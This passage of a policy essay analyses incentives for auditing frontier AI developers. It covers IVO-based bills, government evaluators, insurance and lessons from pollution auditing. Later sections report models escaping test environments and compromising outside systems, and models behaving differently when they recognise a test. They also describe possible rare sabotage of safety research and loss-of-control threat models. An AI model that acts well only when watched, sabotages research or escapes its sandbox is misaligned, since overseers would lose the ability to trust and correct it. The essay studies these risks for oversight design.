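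Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a version of this idea into model legislation, which calls the private regulators independent verification organisations (IVOs). What a developer would gain from passing an IVO's assessment varies:

- California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. It failed in 2026.
- Connecticut passed a law in the spring of 2026 that sets up a pilot lasting several years. A state department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
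- Fathom favours a "rebuttable presumption", according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken more than ordinary care, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise.

Suppose a developer's models do $10 million of harm in an average year, and victims recover 60% of that in court. A full shield would save the developer $6 million a year. A presumption that halved the victims' chances would save it $3 million. Either saving could persuade a developer to seek a certificate that no law requires. But the certificate saves the developer the same amount however carefully the IVO checked, so the developer will prefer the IVO most likely to grant it. The full shield also removes the developer's financial reason to take any precaution that the IVO didn't ask for, while the presumption leaves half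 of that reason.

The essay in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law and AI also published, objects that developers would be hiring their own referees. This objection is strong because competition improves an auditor's methods only if her customers want better ones, and drivers who had to pass emissions tests seemed to want lenient testing.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill based on IVOs is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One of the Democrats, Lori Trahan, has since proposed a revised version. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, and that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined it.

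The July text would require two kinds of outside audit. Large frontier developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million, would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. Very large developers, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, would also retain an IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough.

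A developer whose first audit finds that it broke its framework could be fined up to $1 million for each day of the violation. If a developer promised in its framework to monitor every AI agent, but its monitor missed a third of them for forty days, the fine could reach $40 million. Even if the auditor had only a 5% chance of finding the gap, leaving it open would then be as expensive, on average, as spending $2 million to close it. However, courts may impose much less than the maximum, and a developer could avoid the risk by promising less, but only down to the minimum requirements the government would set for frameworks.

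The July text forbids a developer to make the compliance auditor's pay depend on the audit's results. It has no such rule for IVOs and leaves their conflicts of interest to later regulations. It also does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one, although the later regulations could.

In other ways, an IVO would be in a stronger position than today's embedded evaluators. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes before officials saw it. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The developer could redact the public version of a report only for listed reasons, such as trade secrets and national security. METR had nobody to appeal to when Anthropic removed most of METR's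 best evidence, but under this proposal officials could challenge a redaction, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce could read the full report to settle the dispute.

### Would the threat of losing a licence keep verifiers honest?

Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, defend the bill in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). They recall that Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and found that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. If Anthropic had kept quiet, no independent institution would have discovered those break-ins. This is a good argument for having auditors, but it doesn't settle who should choose them. Fathom answers that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field".

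Under the July text, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This comes close to vigilant pay, because the IVO would lose its income for missing a failure but not for finding one.

The threat of losing a licence, like the threat of losing a reputation, is weaker for an IVO with few clients. Suppose all its clients are equally profitable, and one will leave unless it gets a lenient report. The IVO loses one client if it reports honestly, and all of them if it loses its licence. With ten clients, leniency is more profitable only if the chance of losing the licence is below 10%. With two clients, it is more profitable whenever that chance is below 50%. Few developers are very large, so most IVOs would be closer to the second case.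 And if only two or three IVOs had licences, the government might hesitate to revoke one, as it would presumably hesitate to revoke the licence of a Big Four accounting firm.

It would also be hard to prove an IVO wrong. Under the July text, a model's risk is acceptable if the expected benefits outweigh it. An IVO that approved a model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 billion, could defend its decision by estimating the benefits at $200 billion. Unless a disaster occurred, officials would have little evidence to refute that estimate.

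The government could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, much like a backcheck in Gujarat. But the text doesn't require a different IVO to do it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that perfect replication may be impossible, because models don't always give the same answer and some of the necessary information is secret.

The exception for problems that an IVO has reported also tempts an IVO to protect its licence by listing every weakness it can think of, with a remedy for each. A long list makes it harder to see which items matter, and Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings when it failed.

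Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. Under the July text, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing proof. A careless IVO would therefore risk little apart from its licence. Some protection from lawsuits makes sense, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor and few would take the work unprotected.

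The developer also risks little by ignoring an IVO. The July text would fine the developer for refusing access or failing to report, but not for rejecting the IVO's advice, unless it also broke its own framework. The government might also lack the staff to follow up. The Under Secretary would write the rules, license the IVOs and review their reports, but *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the post in a single line among its definitions, which doesn't mention staff or a budget.

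### Government evaluators and approval before release

The SAFE AI Act would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the bill in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the discussion draft that followed would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The government could also limit how fast the capabilities of a company's models grow.

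A developer couldn't replace a government evaluator or cut her pay. But the bank examiners at the New York Fed had the same protection and were still too deferential, and a government evaluator also has political superiors. The Commerce Department already has a small centre that tests AI models. The centre is supposed to be independent, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials there to report informally to one of its offices. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An administration could press such evaluators to pass American models so that they reach the market quickly, or to find fault with a company it dislikes.

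The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections, so a state could act if federal evaluators became too lenient. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That would give a developer a reason to want an evaluator who finds problems, because it would have to pay for the harm even if its model had passed every test. SB 813 would have created the opposite incentive. The main drawback of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

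Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on IVOs for the assessments. Passing an assessment would therefore be worth far more to a developer than under the FRONTIER Act. If a new model would earn $500 million a month, each month of delay would cost the developer that much, giving it a strong reason to favour a quick and friendly IVO. But needing approval would also give the developer a strong reason to show evaluators what they ask to see. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could instead release the model, refuse access and argue in court about fines of up to $1 million a day.

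The EU's code of practice is less strict. Koivula and Tlaie note that it requires developers to get independent assessments in certain situations. The developer chooses the evaluator, and doesn't need an evaluator if its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable in such a small field, but it gives developers an incentive to offer terms that good evaluators will refuse. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance gives developers even more freedom, since they decide when to bring in outside assessors and how much to involve them.

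### Grading audits and disciplining auditors

Customers, investors and officials can't reward thorough audits if they can't tell them from superficial ones. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly judges a particular system.
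- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less trust in the company's statements, and it looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company.

The levels could improve auditors' incentives. If a government agency bought only models with an AAL-2 audit, a developer would have to pay for the additional work to sell to it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audits in their purchasing rules, and Brundage told Fortune that big companies might demand audits of the models they buy. Brundage and colleagues also want a finding to expire automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, so that a developer can't keep using last year's certificate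 for a model it has since changed.

However, an auditor might call a superficial audit AAL-2 to please her client. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards including standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. They would also create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. American experience with inspecting accountants suggests this would help, provided the new body had detailed standards to apply and political support.

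The Partnership on AI suggests that professional bodies should discipline auditors too, by handling complaints and publishing the outcomes. Once insurers can offer it, the Partnership would also require auditors to carry professional indemnity insurance, which compensates clients and others harmed by an auditor's mistakes. An auditor with a record of bad mistakes would then pay more for cover or lose it. But such insurance matters only if people can sue the auditor, and the FRONTIER Act would largely prevent them from suing over a catastrophe.

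Some supporters of these ideas would benefit from them. Employees of METR, Apollo Research, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company helped write Brundage's paper, and the last two organizations also help fund his institute. More auditing would give all four organizations more work or influence.

### A common fund for assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million, so five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million. METR alone was raising money at a rate of about $142 million a year in 2026, so the fund might still need donations, which the proposal also allows.

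The proposal's most useful feature is separating payment from the company's choice, much as the central pool that paid auditors in Gujarat did. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, and its members are the developers whom the assessors would examine. If contributions were voluntary, the members could jointly threaten to stop paying after an embarrassing report, which would give them leverage that none would have alone. Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run the fund, with help from civil society, but a compulsory levy would be a stronger protection. The fund should also repeat some of the assessors' tests to give them a reason to work hard once chosen.

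### Insurers with their own money at risk

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead of IVOs. A developer would need a policy that compensates people harmed by its models. The developer would still choose the insurer and pay the premium, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims.

Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and there is a 5% chance each year of a disaster that uses all of it. The insurer expects to pay out $50 million a year, so an annual premium of $60 million leaves an expected profit of $10 million. If it spends $5 million on an audit that gets the developer to cut the risk to 3%, its expected payout falls to $30 million and, after paying for the audit, its expected profit rises to $25 million. The insurer therefore profits from prevention and, unlike an auditor paid by bounty, loses nothing when the developer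 behaves well.

| Who checks the developer | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker loses by missing a failure | What the developer gains from passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | The developer | The developer | Possibly its licence | A favourable report to the government |
| Government evaluator under the SAFE AI Act | The government | Presumably the government | Reputation, but probably not income | Permission to use or release its model |
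| Assessor paid by a common fund | The fund | AI companies jointly, with donors | Possibly future work | Public trust |
| Insurer | The developer | The developer | The cost of the claims | The insurance it needs, at a lower price |

The Institute for Law and AI gives two reasons for insurers to reduce risk. Insurers with safer customers can charge lower premiums and win business, and after selling a policy, they save money on every accident they prevent. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and use devices that record how people drive.

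An insurer could also hire the auditor itself, so that developers don't hire their own. If it instead relied on an IVO that the developer had chosen, the insurer would bear the losses from the IVO's leniency. Freedman and Hadfield see IVOs and insurance as complementary, because insurers need a trusted outside assessment before they can price catastrophic risks.

### Disasters larger than any policy

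An insurer has little reason to prevent losses it won't have to pay. Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by two percentage points. It would save society $2 billion a year on average, but it would save an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion only $20 million. If the measure cost $30 million, the insurer would not insist on it.

The developer's wealth covers part of the gap, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has much more to lose than its insurer. But once damages exceed everything the developer owns, neither the developer nor the insurer has a financial reason to prevent further damage. An insurer can also ignore a catastrophe that would kill most of humanity, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

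Developers could also cover one another's losses, as American nuclear companies do through the insurer they own together. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophic failures, so that each would want to monitor the rest. If five developers split a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $20 billion. They might then form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, or share safety technology. Developers would know better than an ordinary insurer what to look for, but they are rivals with secrets to protect. An attack that works on one developer's model may also work on the others', so several could need money at the same time.

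Insurers' incentives also depend on who can sue, because an insurer loses no money on harm that nobody is legally required to pay for. Liability like that in the SAFE AI Act would give insurers a reason to examine developers closely, while a shield like SB 813's would remove much of that reason.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers regulate risky behaviour. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argued that insurers can often control it as well as governments can, or better, because they have the information and a financial reason to use it. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) replied that such hopes are exaggerated, and that insurers often lack the ability or incentive to do much about their customers' conduct.

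The history of insurance against hacking supports the sceptics. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' precautions. Insurers learned to price the risk rather than reduce it. CSIS finds the same lack of information in insurance for businesses that use AI. Insurers can't see which models a customer runs or whether it has safeguards, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones, or notice when a customer takes more risks because it has insurance.

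AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. But Google has arranged with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re to offer AI insurance to its cloud customers, though Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* describes such arrangements as exceptions. If a law made insurance mandatory while few insurers would sell it, those few could in effect decide which developers stayed in business.

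Insurers also have an incentive to be careless about rare disasters. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores the risk has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. It can charge less than a careful rival during that time and take its customers, and the managers who set the price may retire before a claim arrives.

Insurance is therefore most promising for harm that is common enough to produce data and small enough to insure, such as an AI agent damaging another company's systems. An insurer that has paid for a few such incidents will want to know how often a developer's monitor fails to catch misbehaving agents, and can charge more until the developer improves the monitor. Some improvements like this would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. For dangers that have never produced a claim, an insurer would know little more than the government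 does and would have less reason than the government to care about them.

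## How far does evidence from other industries apply to AI developers?

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient, whether the company makes cloth or AI models. But the remedies that worked in other industries relied on conditions that may not hold for AI developers.

### When two honest auditors disagree

Backchecks exposed false pollution reports in Gujarat because a second engineer could measure the same chimney and get a comparable number. Some facts about an AI developer are just as easy to check. If an auditor reports that the developer's monitor covered 67% of its AI agents on a given day, a second auditor with the same logs should also get 67%.

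Tests of a model's behaviour are harder to repeat. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* explains that results can change with the prompt, the model version or the surrounding software, and that a model may answer differently even if none of these changes. Suppose a model misbehaves on average once in 1,000 tasks, and two careful auditors each give it 1,000 tasks. Each has a 63% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once, so nearly half the time only one will report it. Paying auditors for accuracy based on such a comparison would therefore penalise some who had worked honestly.

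Details that don't appear in the published numbers can also determine a test's conclusion. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models. None of the results counted as confirmed under their six-point check. The study is small, but it suggests that anyone backchecking an AI evaluation needs the code and settings as well as the score.

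### Is auditing premature?

Cotra thinks the difficulty is more fundamental for the risk of losing control of AI. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on tests of how well their models do what people intend, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. It is also hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will suddenly become much more capable. No company's public safety claims cover all the important questions.

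She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risk, testing them in various ways, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Companies could then copy one another's successful methods. Outside scientists, who gain less from rapid AI development than company employees do, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

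However, much of an auditor's work doesn't require measuring this risk. She can already find out whether a monitor was running, who approved a release, and how well the company protects its models from theft. Brundage and colleagues recommend starting with the lower assurance levels while researchers develop methods for the higher ones. They also argue that publication can't replace auditing, since some details have to stay confidential.

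Standards may also develop through auditing. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, found that public bodies in aviation, health care and several other fields learned from continued access to companies' information. This helped them write more standardised guidelines and, over time, leave more of the work to private auditors. Manheim argues more generally that policymakers are better off with imperfect evaluations than with no evidence. But Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, also warn that current approaches to auditing can be actively harmful and that industry-led standards lack credibility.

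Cotra considers auditing and verification valuable, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do first. Her objection is convincing for overall verdicts. If an auditor certifies that a company is unlikely to lose control of its models, a second measurement can't settle whether the auditor is right. The objection is much weaker for audits of whether a company kept its promises.

### Failures that come too late

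An auditor has less to fear from missing a failure if nobody finds out, or if the failure is so bad that nobody can punish her afterwards. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes loss of control as an outcome in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A government might be unable to take back an auditor's fee after such a disaster.

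Even disasters that society survives may be too rare to show which auditors are careless. Suppose there are five developers, and careless auditing doubles each one's yearly risk of catastrophe from 0.5% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 78% with careful auditors and 61% with careless ones. Such a decade would therefore be weak evidence of careful auditing.

Smaller failures are more common. Holz notes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. A regulator could ask whether each company's auditor had noticed the weaknesses that made this possible. But Holz adds that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what happened. That may be slightly overstated, since the victims could have noticed something, but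 a regulator that learns of incidents only from developers will mostly judge auditors by the failures developers choose to disclose.

Small failures may also be a poor guide to large ones. Aviation investigators can learn from near-collisions because they often have the same causes as crashes. A model that deliberately deceived its developer might instead behave well until it was likely to succeed. According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute tested the model for three days and found no sabotage of AI safety research. But the institute warned that the model might attempt sabotage extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it.

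### Models that recognise a test

A model can also mislead an auditor by behaving well only when it detects a test. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and real use and asked which was which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their company's older models.

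It is less clear how much this ability changes behaviour. Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

Other studies found smaller or less consistent effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on the models' behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier research in which the effects differed in size and direction between models.

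*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks it suspected were tests and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because a task that looks like a test may also be more obviously dangerous. In one case, a model suspected a test and thought it should perhaps refuse to pour a liquid, but poured it anyway, partly because it guessed that the testers wanted it to.

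An auditor can't assume the effect is small for the model she is testing. Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in early tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. That was honest, but an auditor paid only for completed assessments would have had a reason to give one anyway.

Models' remarks are also an unreliable sign of whether they recognise a test. In the UK institute's tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when asked which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models.

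A willing company and an honest auditor can therefore both be wrong about a model. A second auditor who repeats the same test may be misled in the same way, and their matching results will look like confirmation. The problem is simpler in factories, where a plant can switch on its filters before an announced visit but surprise visits expose this. An AI auditor could instead examine records of a model's behaviour in real use. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce replied that random samples don't help people anticipate new problems.

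Apollo Research wants auditors to have access to a model's internal workings. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with recognising tests in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. An outside auditor can't repeat that experiment through the public product. Access therefore matters more in AI than in pollution control, where an inspector can bring her own instruments.

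### Few developers and few auditors

The Gujarat experiment randomly divided hundreds of plants between two auditing systems. Stein and colleagues assume that the frontier AI market has about six companies. Six developers can be divided evenly between an old and a new auditing system in only 20 ways. Chance alone would therefore make all three developers under the new system do better than all three under the old one 1 time in 20, so an experiment this small could not detect a modest improvement.

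A lottery would also be an awkward way to choose auditors. With four qualified candidates, an auditor would have a one in four chance of getting the same developer again the next year, so she would still have some reason to please it. The candidates also have different skills, and a specialist in biological risks can't replace one in deception. Taking the choice away from the company removes the conflict of interest, so an independent body could achieve much the same result by appointing auditors for their expertise.

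Having few developers also makes it easier for a government to do the work itself. Stein and colleagues compared nine American and European auditing regimes, which cover airliners, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where a few companies dominated the industry, and where the risks were severe, uncertain, expensive to check or involved sensitive information. From this pattern, the researchers derived a rule with three steps:

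1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, or if checking them is expensive or requires sensitive information, a public body or auditors it appoints should do the work. Companies should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them. A large number of less sensitive audits favours private auditors.
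3. Give each part of the audit to the kind of auditor that suits it.

If the rule were applied to AI, public bodies would run the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could review companies' management and security, and test models from the outside. The researchers estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this. They calculated that matching aviation's staffing, adjusted for the size of the AI industry in 2024, would take 600 to 900 people, and matching accounting's would take fewer than 30.

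The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't assess whether the audits work. Aviation is one of its examples of heavy government involvement, but the FAA relied on Boeing's employees to certify parts of the 737 MAX. The rule makes sense mainly because lenient audits do the most damage where the possible harm is greatest.

### Planting faults to test auditors

A planted fault can test an auditor even when a second test can't show who was right. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that auditors had difficulty finding sabotage planted by researchers. A regulator could plant faults to learn whether its own auditors have the same difficulty, without waiting for a disaster.

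When a regulator tests an auditor with planted faults, the auditor must not know where they are. *CrossAudit* (2026) gave AI auditors 30 artificial pieces of scientific work, 20 of which contained a total of 43 planted defects. But the answer key was accidentally left exposed, so the paper could no longer claim that the auditors had worked without it. A regulator also needs to include work with no planted faults, because an auditor who calls everything sabotage will catch every case. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore recommends reporting an auditor's false alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

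A few planted faults can identify an auditor who isn't looking, but they can't rank good auditors precisely. An auditor who finds 12 of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

Researchers can plant a fault in a model. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. A developer could give an auditor a model like this among ordinary ones to see whether her methods reveal the hidden behaviour. Finding it would not prove that she could catch a model whose deception nobody had designed.

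### Which lessons carry over?

| Lesson from other industries | Does it apply to AI developers? | Reason or substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Don't let a company choose and pay its own auditor | Directly | An auditor who needs the company's money or permission has the same reason to be lenient |
| Attach deadlines and penalties to findings | Directly | Any company can ignore a warning that costs it nothing |
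| Check random samples of an auditor's work | Directly, for logs and other records | A second auditor can read the same records |
| Reward and protect employees who report violations | Directly, where a law covers the violation | Engineers often know about a gap before an auditor does |
| Repeat the auditor's measurements | With a substitute, for models' behaviour | Planted faults |
| Assign auditors by lottery | With a substitute | Appointment by a body independent of the developers |
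| Visit without warning | With a substitute | Records of real use and access to models' internal workings |
| Learn from accidents | With a substitute | Prompt reports of smaller incidents |
| Judge auditors by the disasters they fail to prevent | No | The worst failures are too rare, and may be final |
| Rely on an auditor's fear of losing many other clients | No | There are only a few frontier developers |
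| Expect improvements as large as in Gujarat | No | The size depended on local fees, penalties and habits of cheating |

Most of the substitutes still need testing at AI developers. Six companies are too few for an experiment, but one company may have hundreds of internal systems that run AI agents. It could let an outside body randomly choose half of them for surprise checks, and later compare how often the monitors failed in each half.
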